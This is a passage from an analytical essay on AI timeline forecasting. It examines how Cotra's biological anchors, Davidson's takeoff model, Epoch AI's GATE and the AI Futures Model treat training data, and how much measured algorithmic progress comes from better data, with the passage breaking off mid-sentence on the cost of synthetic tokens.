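Cotra's genome anchor needs far less data because it assumes a much smaller model, with one parameter for each of the roughly 750 million bytes in the human genome. For a model of that size, the scaling law gives 21 billion samples, compared with 650 trillion for the neural network anchors. Even with years of experience per sample, its median training compute is below that of the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a compact model. If they could, training a model to learn new video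 games like a person would have cost only a few million dollars, and nobody had managed it.

*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the evolution anchor counts the computation in animals' neurons but not the computation needed to simulate the world they evolved in. One reader replied that if the neurons take 10^25 operations per simulated second, spending another 4 × 10^24 on the environment would raise the total by only 40 per cent. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 10^12 operations per second for every 10-metre square, or roughly a high-end graphics card each. But giving every worm a graphics card would add about seven orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how detailed the world must be for intelligence to evolve, so the calculation cannot settle whether the environment can be ignored. The objection has little effect on Cotra's median, because the anchor has a weight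 of only 10 per cent, but it weakens the use of evolution as an upper limit.

### Experiments on horizon length

Jacob Hilton and colleagues tested some of these assumptions in 2023 by training RL agents of different sizes. They used Procgen (a set of video games with randomly generated levels), the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task built from images of handwritten digits. In the toy task, they could vary how far ahead the training algorithm took rewards into account.

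In Cotra's formula, the data required is proportional to the horizon. Hilton and colleagues found that it was the sum of a part that depended only on the task and a part proportional to the horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task requires 1,000 units of data at any horizon, plus one unit per second of horizon. Lengthening the horizon from 1 second to 100 seconds then raises the requirement by about 10 per cent, compared with 100-fold under strict proportionality. Lengthening it from 1 second to a year raises the requirement about 30,000-fold, compared with about 30 million-fold.

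This lowers the estimates for long horizons, but the toy task did not include rewards that are rare as well as late. Such rewards could raise the estimates again, because an agent may need many more attempts before it learns anything. The experiments support the general form of the neural network anchors, since compute requirements in RL also followed a power law in model size, with an exponent similar to the one for language models. The constant factor varied greatly between environments, so a forecaster would have to measure it for the task in question, which nobody can yet do for running a company or a research programme.

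### Replacing the old data ratio with Chinchilla's

Cotra took the exponent of 0.8 largely from scaling experiments that OpenAI published in 2020. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found a constant ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which implies an exponent of 1. The two rules give the same data requirement for a model with about 4 billion parameters. At 3 × 10^14 parameters, the newer rule requires about nine times as many samples, and so about nine times as much compute.

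In an online discussion of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, Hilton made a similar calculation and thought the change would push timelines back by a few years, to the extent that one trusts the neural network anchors. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the discovery should shorten timelines, because developers could now reach any given performance with less compute. The blogger nostalgebraist explained why the biological anchors model gives the opposite result. Its forecast is for an AI model that takes as much compute to run as a brain, which fixes the number of parameters. If better training lets a smaller model do the same work, the forecast does not change unless someone manually lowers the parameter estimate. The practical effect was smaller than this argument suggests, because Cotra's range for the exponent already included 1 and higher values.

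The brain's size may also be the wrong starting point. A comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* points out that extra data is very hard for an animal to get, because doubling it requires living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. Brains may therefore have evolved to be larger so that animals could learn more from limited experience. A developer with plenty of data could get the same performance from a model with fewer parameters.

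The loss law allows such a trade, but gives an absurd answer for the brain. It implies that a brain with 3 × 10^14 parameters and a billion seconds of experience, counted as 3 billion tokens, is no better than a model with about 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. Models of that size are far below human ability. People learn much more per word than the law predicts, perhaps because they choose what to attend to, or because they inherit some of what they need from evolution. The comment may be right that a transformative model could be smaller than a brain, but Chinchilla's law cannot show how much smaller.

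### What the forecast got wrong

In 2020, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she moved it to 2040, partly because of data. She had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to start very rapid progress, and that AI systems could do this without learning new skills as efficiently as people, which made short horizons more plausible. Programming also has unusually good data. Developers can use public code, companies' private code, recordings of engineers at work and exercises that earlier models generate. Most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it.

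By 2026, even 2040 seemed late to many forecasters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to software efficiency. She had expected it to grow by about 30 per cent a year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, but it roughly tripled each year. Training compute also grew faster than she had expected, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's takeoff model, which builds on Cotra's compute requirements, and got a date of about 2030.

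The retrospective plays down the choice of horizon because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. But this result depends on Cotra's weights. For someone confident in a short or a long horizon, the difference is seven orders of magnitude. Effective compute would take almost 13 years to grow that much at the rate she expected, and about seven at the actual rate. Faster growth in effective compute thus makes the data parameter matter less for the forecast date, as long as enough data exists for such large training runs.

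*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also uses measurements by the research organisation METR to rule out a horizon of seconds, because by early 2026 AI systems could do many tasks that take people hours and were close to doing tasks that take a day. This confuses the time a task would take a person, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is how much experience a model needs before it gets one learning signal. A model can learn mostly by predicting the next token, with a horizon of about a second, and then complete a task that takes a person several hours. METR's results are therefore compatible with a short horizon, and may even support one, since they suggest that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer tasks.

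## Models that fold data into effective compute

Cotra calculated how much data a transformative model would need, although she did not price it. Tom Davidson's takeoff framework, Epoch AI's GATE and the AI Futures Model all came later and omit this calculation. In these models, AI capabilities depend on effective compute, which is training compute (T) multiplied by software efficiency (A). Better data may raise A, but the equations do not track how much data exists, so a simulated developer never runs out of data.

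### Davidson's 10,000-fold gap

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extends the biological anchors model to the years when AI takes over human work. He assumes some amount of compute would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) with 2020 algorithms, and that better software only lowers this amount. By AGI he means AI that could readily do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from using it and could adapt their work within a year.

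His best guess is that AGI would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10^32. Between these two points, the share of tasks AI can do rises with effective compute. Getting from 20 to 100 per cent therefore takes 10,000 times as much effective compute.

The evidence for this gap is weak, and Davidson finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, for a total of about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brain size suggests about two orders of magnitude. In people, a 10 per cent larger brain goes with roughly five more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add 120 points. An AI model ten times larger needs about 100 times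 the training compute.

Data affects the estimate only through horizon length. If AI can learn the first 20 per cent of tasks from feedback every few seconds, but some other tasks need a month of experience per learning signal, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude. The framework therefore treats a shortage of quick feedback as a need for more compute.

To find out how fast developers would cross the gap, Davidson splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors: software efficiency, operations per dollar and dollars spent. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency (r = 1.25). He then adds complications one at a time.

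| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Four orders of magnitude at about half an order a year | 8 |
| Human investment modelled in more detail | 12 |
| AI also speeds up research and economic growth | 5 |
| Median of simulations with varied parameters | 3 |

The last step shortens takeoff partly because a large gap is impossible if AGI is easy to train, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. The median takeoff is 2.9 years, and 80 per cent of the simulations fall between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

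Davidson acknowledges as a limitation that the framework "models software and compute as inputs to AI development, but not data/environments". He does include other bottlenecks: a shortage of compute for experiments can slow software research, and tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the benefit from those it can. His elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.67, so automating half of them raises output at most eightfold. He could have modeled data in the same way, as an input that other inputs only partly replace.

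### How much text the gap requires

In the eight-year calculation, software efficiency doubles every 2.2 years and rises about 12-fold, so physical training compute has to grow about 800-fold to make up the rest. On the compute-optimal path, tokens grow with the square root of compute, so developers would need about 28 times as much text by the end. Kim and colleagues put the growth of web text at 3 per cent a year, which would increase the supply by only 27 per cent over the same period.

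A moderate shortfall in text would cause only a short delay. According to the loss law, a developer with 14 times as much text instead of 28 needs only 25 per cent more compute, which adds about three months at Davidson's later growth rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. With seven times as much text, the developer needs four times the compute, which adds a year and a half. If text grows less than about fourfold, no amount of compute can make up for the shortfall.

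Repeating old text relaxes this limit but does not remove it. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that repeating a dataset can help no more than having about 16 times as much new text, and that extra parameters lose value too. Given both limits, even unlimited compute does no better than a compute-optimal run on about ten times as much new text, well short of 28 times. Kim and colleagues' training methods could in principle make up the rest. But their best ensemble used thousands of times as much compute as a single pass over the same text, so it would add at least three orders of magnitude to a gap that is already four.

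Developers can therefore cross the gap with compute alone only if they can also use compute to produce several times today's supply of useful data. Models must be able to learn the remaining 80 per cent of tasks from that data, and developers must get it in time. If AI speeds up software research, software closes more of the gap and developers need less new text, but they may have three years to get it instead of eight. These figures are rough because the loss law measures text prediction, while Davidson's scale measures the share of tasks AI can do.

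### Later updates to Davidson's parameters

With the same training requirements as the biological anchors model, Davidson's framework gave a median date for AGI of 2043 instead of 2053. In 2025 John Crox published a review of the framework, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls a "thorough report card". Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, while the online version of the model started from about 2.5-fold. Correcting the growth rate alone moved the central date for full automation from 2040 to 2034.

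Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. Davidson had guessed that going from 1 to 100 per cent takes six orders of magnitude more compute. Together, these figures lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 operations. With both changes, the date moved to 2028. Crox's central scenario also allowed for slower growth in spending and research staff, and still reached full automation in 2027 or 2028. His aggressive scenario gave 2026, his conservative one gave 2035, and his mean estimate was 2030.

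The two changes have opposite effects on the need for data. Lowering the compute requirement 5,000-fold reduces the text needed for full automation about 70-fold on the compute-optimal path. But physical compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the text for the largest training runs would have to double every year, and developers would use up the existing supply sooner.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) embeds a similar account of AI development in a model of the whole economy. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, chips, research and other capital. Spending on chips and research produces effective compute, which automates tasks. Automation raises output, and the planner can invest part of the increase in more AI. With median parameters, the model reaches AGI in 2034.

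For software efficiency, *GATE* uses Jones's equation with research spending I in place of research labour:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ I^λ A^(−β)

The constant θ is the productivity of research spending, and λ and β have the same roles as before. Operations per dollar follow an equation of the same form. A system can also do more tasks if it uses more compute while running. If C is the effective compute used in training, and the system may use up to i times the normal amount of compute on a task, its capability is that of a system trained with

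C × i^(1/m)

where m is between 1 and 2. With C = 10^30, i = 100 and m = 2, the system performs as if developers had trained it with 10^31 operations. *GATE* limits this substitution to a few orders of magnitude, because no amount of thinking time makes up for a model that is far too small. It sets no limit on how far compute can replace data.

The paper treats effective compute as "a sufficient statistic for tracking AI capabilities", meaning that tracking them requires no other information about the inputs. According to its introduction, the part of the model on AI development "abstracts away from important non-compute inputs like data availability and quality".

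To justify this, *GATE* cites scaling laws, including Hoffmann and colleagues', as evidence that simple functions of compute predict performance very well. Hoffmann and colleagues' law supports that claim only while parameters and tokens grow together. In that case, if both exponents are 0.35, the reducible loss is proportional to T^(−0.175), so compute is the only variable. Once the amount of text stops growing, a forecaster also needs to know D.

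Users of the online version can change settings such as the returns to research, the limits of hardware and the compute required for full automation. They can imitate a data shortage by raising the compute requirement, but this only delays automation until the economy can afford the compute. If σ is below 1 and the data never arrives, full automation would never happen, so any such delay is too short. Lowering the maximum for software efficiency doesn't solve this, because physical compute can still grow.

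### The AI Futures Model

The first version of the AI Futures Model, from December 2025, extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and converted the result into the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. The model has no brain-based estimate of how much compute AGI needs. Its main inputs are forecasts of the leading company's compute and research staff. In the model, software progress speeds up as AI automates coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The model produces dates for the Automated Coder, for an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete, and for superintelligence.

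*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the August revision, added methods based on company revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. For the simplest uplift calculation, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Taking everything into account, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030.

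All versions assume, in the AI Futures Project's words, that "any data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress". Lifland guesses that modelling data explicitly would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least if developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data. For now he corrects for the omission by judgement. In December 2025 he moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data bottlenecks and unknown mistakes in the model, but he did not say how much of the delay was due to each. Visitors to the project's website can choose their own parameter values, but they cannot adjust the data assumption because it is not a parameter.

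The assumption that data improves in proportion to algorithms is stronger during takeoff than it is today. Suppose, for illustration, that half of current growth in software efficiency comes from better data. If automated researchers then make algorithmic progress ten times faster, a model with this assumption also makes data progress ten times faster, so total growth is ten times faster. If data kept improving only at its present pace, total growth would be 5.5 times faster. Which estimate is closer depends on whether AI can speed up data production as much as it speeds up work on algorithms.

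### Equal effective compute, different skills

In all three forecasting models, two AI models trained with the same algorithms and 10^26 operations each have the same effective compute and can do the same share of tasks, even if one learns mostly from computer code and the other mostly from medical records. In reality, the first could repair a program and the second could interpret a patient's history. If each can do 20 per cent of tasks, together they might cover anything from 20 to 40 per cent, depending on how much their tasks overlap, which effective compute does not measure.

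The number also depends on which capability someone uses to measure software efficiency. The first model would have the higher A on a programming test, and the second would have the higher A on a medical test. An average over many tests could be equal for both, but it would still not show what either can do.

Davidson's own evidence suggests this unevenness, since language models seem likely to solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than others. His framework accounts for the difference by placing harder tasks further up a single scale of effective compute. This works for tasks that AI learns late because they are complex. But a task can also be hard because nobody has recorded how people do it. In the framework, AI masters that task too once effective compute reaches 10^36, even if it is still unrecorded.

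The AI Futures Project's August revision calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught", and the project's website now shows Epoch AI's capabilities index by default. But the model calculates the index directly from effective compute. The index stands at 161 and rises by 15 points a year at the current rate of progress, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points. The model still relies on a single number, so it cannot show a lack of data in one field.

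A recent disagreement about superintelligence centres on coverage. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Their biggest single source of evidence is a METR report on the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

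Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this report concerns only AI research. People with longer timelines often argue that the next step depends on collecting data in other fields, and faster AI research at one company does not show that they are wrong. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but is undecided. The AI Futures Model uses only a rough conversion to get from AI research to everything else.

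### Does the trend already include data?

Forecasters have a reasonable argument for leaving data out. Capability grew in the past while developers were also finding more and better data, so extending that trend also extends the growth in data. *GATE* makes the related point that "few factors rival compute, duly adjusted for software improvements, in predictive power".

The record so far supports this. If a lack of data had been holding AI back, forecasts based on compute should have predicted progress too early, but most have predicted it too late. The METR report estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. However, compute also grew faster than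 Davidson expected, which could have hidden some slowdown from a lack of data.

A trend can also continue for a while after the supply of new data stops. At the compute-optimal point, a small amount of extra compute lowers the loss equally whether it goes into parameters or text, so developers who run out of text are held back little at first. The table shows the loss law's predictions when the amount of text stays fixed and each text is used once. The second column gives the increase in compute that would have lowered the loss by the same amount if the text had grown too.

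| Increase in compute with fixed text | Equivalent increase with growing text |
|---|---|
| 10× | 6.4× |
| 100× | 19× |
| 1,000× | 32× |
| 10,000× | 42× |
| unlimited | 52× |

If compute grows fourfold a year with no new text, that growth raises effective compute 3.4-fold in the first year, 2.5-fold in the second and 1.9-fold in the third. Test scores are noisy, so a forecaster could easily miss the first year's shortfall, especially if algorithms were improving faster at the time. An unbroken trend is therefore good evidence that data was not a serious limit a few years ago, but weaker evidence that it is not one today.

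Developers also increased their use of training text largely by drawing on text that already existed. Between Chinchilla in 2022 and Llama 3 in 2024, the amount of training text grew more than threefold a year, far faster than the web. Extending the growth rate of training text makes sense only if developers still have plenty of unused text or can make more.

The AI Futures Project partly accepted this objection when it built its model. It listed data, compute and labour among the inputs that would not keep growing at the same rates forever. It forecast slower growth in compute and labour, but made no separate forecast for data.

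In August, Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that methods based on coding tasks, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. This agreement is little evidence about whether data will limit progress, because all three methods use the same forecast of effective compute. If that forecast missed a data shortage, all three would be wrong in the same direction. Each method also extends a trend from the same few years, and two of them measure programming, where training material is unusually plentiful.

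### Buying what is scarce

Trends may also survive a shortage because companies spend money on whatever is holding them back. The cost alone would hardly change the forecasts. If a developer moved 10 per cent of its compute budget to data, the lost compute would delay takeoff by about six weeks at Davidson's 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Moving half the budget would delay it by nine months. Both delays are small compared with an 80 per cent range of 0.8 to 12.5 years, so leaving out the price of data would be a harmless simplification.

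Data's share of the budget may not stay small, though. If σ is below 1, that share grows as compute gets cheaper relative to data. Some data also takes time to produce, no matter how much a company spends. A company can pay for a thousand year-long research projects at once, but it still has to wait a year to learn which succeeded.

Davidson's model includes a lag between hardware research and the production of better chips, because manufacturers may have to upgrade or build factories first. In Epoch AI's *GATE*, each additional unit of compute costs more when the supply expands quickly. Neither model has a similar delay or rising cost for data. Adding one would require estimating how quickly the supply of useful data responds to spending, which probably differs greatly between computer code and clinical trial results.

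## How much measured software progress comes from better data

Forecasters who leave data out of their equations still include some of its effects, because better data raises software efficiency (A). If much of the past growth in A came from better data, forecasters who extend this growth are assuming that developers can keep improving their data just as quickly. In the most direct experiment so far, better data produced at least half of the gains in small models. The share for the largest models is unknown, but even a third could determine whether a takeoff model predicts an intelligence explosion.

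### How researchers measure software efficiency

Researchers can't observe A directly, so they estimate it by comparing how much training compute models from different years needed to reach the same result. If a 2023 model scored 70 per cent on a test after 10^24 training operations, and a 2025 model got the same score after 10^23, then A rose tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

This method counts everything except compute as software, so A rises with better data as well as better algorithms. Researchers usually call the total "algorithmic progress". Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI, thinks this name is probably a bit of a misnomer.

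Ho describes two ways to estimate the growth rate. The first is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and fit a line to the decline in the training compute they needed. Few models qualify, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, A would grow 240-million-fold.

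The second way is to fit a single equation for compute, capability and release date to many models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) did this with over 200 models and found that A grew about threefold a year. The equation assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

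### From threefold to tenfold a year

Many forecasts used the threefold figure, but several newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's review includes the sixfold estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and estimates by Aaron Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Growth in A per year | Range | Training covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pretraining |
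| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2–40× | Mostly pretraining |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 6× | 2–50× | Mostly pretraining |
| Scher (2025) | 20× | 2–200× | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho's current best guess | 10× | 2–50× | All training |

The last row is a judgement because developers publish little about how much compute they use after pretraining, but gains at that stage are clearly large. Early reasoning models matched older models on science and maths tests with about a tenth of the training compute. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied downloadable reasoning models. Among those whose pretrained versions predicted text equally well, scores on Epoch's capabilities index still rose about half as fast as the best scores for downloadable models. An estimate of A based only on text prediction would miss this improvement.

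### Gains that grow with scale

Ho finds his own estimate hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have risen a million-fold between them. Yet their designs are fairly similar.

Part of the explanation may be that some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarises a 2025 paper led by Hans Gundlach, finds that such improvements account for most of the efficiency gains in pretraining over the past decade. Gundlach's team compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of over 20,000-fold,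 or 2.23-fold a year. The team's largest experiments used only about 10^18 operations, so this estimate extrapolates over five orders of magnitude.

Most of the estimated gain came from the switch to transformers and from the finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that developers should train smaller models on more text. That finding counts as an algorithmic improvement, but developers could use it only because they had more text available. They also cannot repeat the gain once they have reached the best ratio of text to parameters.

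Gains that depend on scale can make the returns to software research (r) look too high. Forecasters estimate r by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research inputs. Developers were increasing their training compute while A grew, but hardware would stay roughly fixed during a software intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its old methods would have needed 10^26 for the same performance, so A seems to have grown 3.3-fold. At the previous year's scale of 10^25 operations, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones.

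On a logarithmic scale, the second figure is about a quarter lower, which would reduce an r of 1.4 to about 1.1. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training compute grows little in that time.

### The case for data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of the progress that forecasters attribute to algorithms came from training data that increasingly resembled the tasks used to test models. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 even though he considers their design and training setup practically identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic maths problems, code and multiple-choice questions.

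Llama 2 probably still stores more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't measure that. Part of the measured growth in A may therefore come from developers concentrating on the skills that benchmarks cover. Forecasters who use A for all cognitive work would then overstate progress on other skills.

Millidge says his argument rests on experience in the field, not on detailed evidence. He also names some important algorithmic advances, above all the methods that made RL work for language models. Spending on data supports his argument to some extent. Surge AI and Scale AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion a year, mostly from AI developers as far as he could tell.

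Synthetic data can also make A look higher than it is. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Epoch AI's review notes that copying a larger model reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability but doesn't produce a model more capable than the original. Ho finds Millidge's explanation plausible but not fully convincing, because some researchers tried to exclude imitation and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

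### Training old models on new data

Millidge proposed training both an old and a new type of model on both old and new data, using the same compute each time. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment of this kind that combined seven model recipes with seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model. The text ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a carefully filtered selection from a much larger web archive. The experimenters scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

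At 10^19 operations, the 2025 training text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the 2025 model recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. These reductions equal 1.51-fold a year for data and 1.24-fold a year for model recipes. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 66 per cent of the combined gain.

However, the gains from the recipe and the text overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44-fold, but changing both improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If we credit the text with its full 12-fold gain, the new recipe adds 1.25-fold and data's share is 92 per cent. If we credit the recipe first, the text adds fourfold and data's share is 52 per cent.

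The share could be lower for large models. Removing useless text helps a small model a lot because it can store little. A large model can also learn from lower-quality text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times. Some improvements in model design also help only in large training runs. If better data still contributed a 1.51-fold gain each year while A grew threefold, its share would be 38 per cent.

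On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic data, RL environments and text written by experts, and developers now spend heavily on these. Including them would raise the share of measured software progress that comes from better data.

The measured benefit of better data also depends on the choice of tests. Training on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, gave much worse results than training on OpenWebText, probably because the tests mostly use ordinary English. The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a programming test.

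The most important finding for forecasters may be that most of the collections are selections from the same archive of web pages. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* calls this "consumption of a finite stock". Once a developer has removed nearly all the useless pages, better filtering can add little.

### Better use of data and better data

Ho and colleagues also tried to work out whether software progress had made parameters or data more productive. In the loss law, this means multiplying N by a factor v and D by a factor h, both of which grow over time:

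L = E + a/(vN)^p + b/(hD)^q

Software efficiency is then A = v × h. In their best fit, most of the growth was in h, so the same number of tokens had the effect of a larger and larger number. Economists call this data-augmenting progress. Cunningham and colleagues mention the finding as a reason to think data will not become a bottleneck.

To see why, suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and A grows threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. With equal exponents, vN and hD must each grow by the square root of 12, about 3.5-fold, to stay on the compute-optimal path. How much new text developers need depends on how much of this growth comes from h.

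| Source of the threefold growth in A | Growth in text needed per year |
|---|---|
| Data only (h triples) | 1.15× |
| Data and parameters equally | 2× |
| Parameters only (v triples) | 3.5× |

In the first case, developers need only 15 per cent more text each year. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, so a shortage would still develop, but slowly.

Removing spam from the dataset raises h, but so does a training method that helps a model learn more from each token, so the finding does not show that better data caused the growth in h. If better training methods caused most of the growth, text that developers already own could keep becoming more useful, but if filtering caused most of it, h will stop growing when there is little left to filter out. The text needed would then double each year with the same growth in compute.

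The finding is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's review, Ho calls it "pretty weak evidence" because the margins of error are very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attribute most of the progress to parameters instead. The finding also concerns the average value of a token for predicting text, so a forecaster cannot use it to judge whether AI can learn skills that are missing from the data.

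### Anthropic's figures for 2026

AI companies know much more about their own progress than outside researchers do. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published some of the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

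Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes RL and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply there points out that the word "most" allows for larger training runs for the company's biggest models.

A compute-optimal run of 10^26 operations, at 20 tokens per parameter, uses about 18 trillion tokens. Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. Developers who train smaller models for longer need more, about 32 trillion at 60 tokens per parameter. Still, most of these models probably needed less text than a forecaster would have expected from their capabilities. This makes a shortage of data quantity less urgent, but the forecast depends more on continued growth in A, including any part that comes from better data.

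Kaplan's figures cannot show how much software progress comes from better data. Comparing capability with compute measures only total software progress (A), and this "algorithmic progress" can include better text, synthetic data and RL tasks.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower pretraining loss. Kaplan attributes such gains to RL, which needs suitable tasks and verifiers as well as good algorithms.

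Pretraining has also improved quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Better algorithms, more compute, or training on more and better code could explain the acceleration. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train its older models on its newer data, as the experimenters did with public models.

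### What happens to r if data gains run out

Chan and colleagues estimate that r is about 1.4, which means each doubling of cumulative research effort produced about 1.4 doublings of A. If half of the logarithmic growth in A came from data improvements that developers cannot repeat, such as removing spam, then algorithms contributed only about 0.7 of those doublings. Once the data improvements stop, r therefore falls to about 0.7, which is below 1.

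In the growth law, this doubles β from 1.01 to 2.02 while λ stays at 1.40. Each doubling of A then takes about 54 per cent longer than the one before, instead of 24 per cent less time. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. With only half the growth left, the first doubling would take 9 months, the second 14 and the third 21. Moving the researchers who worked on data to algorithms would speed up progress once, but doubling times would still lengthen after that.

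More generally, if a share s of the growth cannot be repeated, r falls to (1 − s)r. The table applies this to three starting values of r. The first is Davidson's 2023 estimate, and the second is Chan and colleagues' estimate. The third adjusts the second by assuming that A grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, with the growth rate of research inputs unchanged.

| Share of growth in A that cannot be repeated | r = 1.25 | r = 1.4 | r = 2.9 |
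|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 38% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1.45 |
| 66% | 0.43 | 0.48 | 1.0 |

With an r of 1.4, acceleration ends if more than about 29 per cent of past growth cannot be repeated. With an r of 2.9, the threshold is about 66 per cent. The uncertainty about how fast A has grown therefore matters as much here as the uncertainty about data's share.

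Only data gains that cannot be repeated should count towards s, and they may be much smaller than the total. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* mentions an argument by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could have found many past improvements by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. If AI could do this much faster, data progress might speed up for a while, although a fixed archive of text would still limit it. AI might also build better RL environments or write better training material than people can, which would add new data instead of selecting from the old.

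A forecaster should also avoid counting diminishing returns twice, because the growth law already includes them through β. If data improvements were getting harder to find throughout the period used to estimate r, the estimate already reflects some of that slowdown. Any further correction should cover only how much faster data improvements will run out than they did in the past.

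## Using compute to produce training data

When better filtering can no longer improve training data much, developers can still use compute to have AI models write new text. Whether this removes the data limit depends on how much compute it takes to generate each synthetic token and how much a model learns from it.

### The cost of a usable token

To produce synthetic data, a model generates text, a filter accepts part of it, and the developer discards the rest. A generator with N_g parameters performs about 2N_g operations for each token it writes. If the filter accepts a share y of the tokens, each accepted token costs

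2N_g / y

operations to produce. A student model with N parameters then takes 6N operations to train on it.

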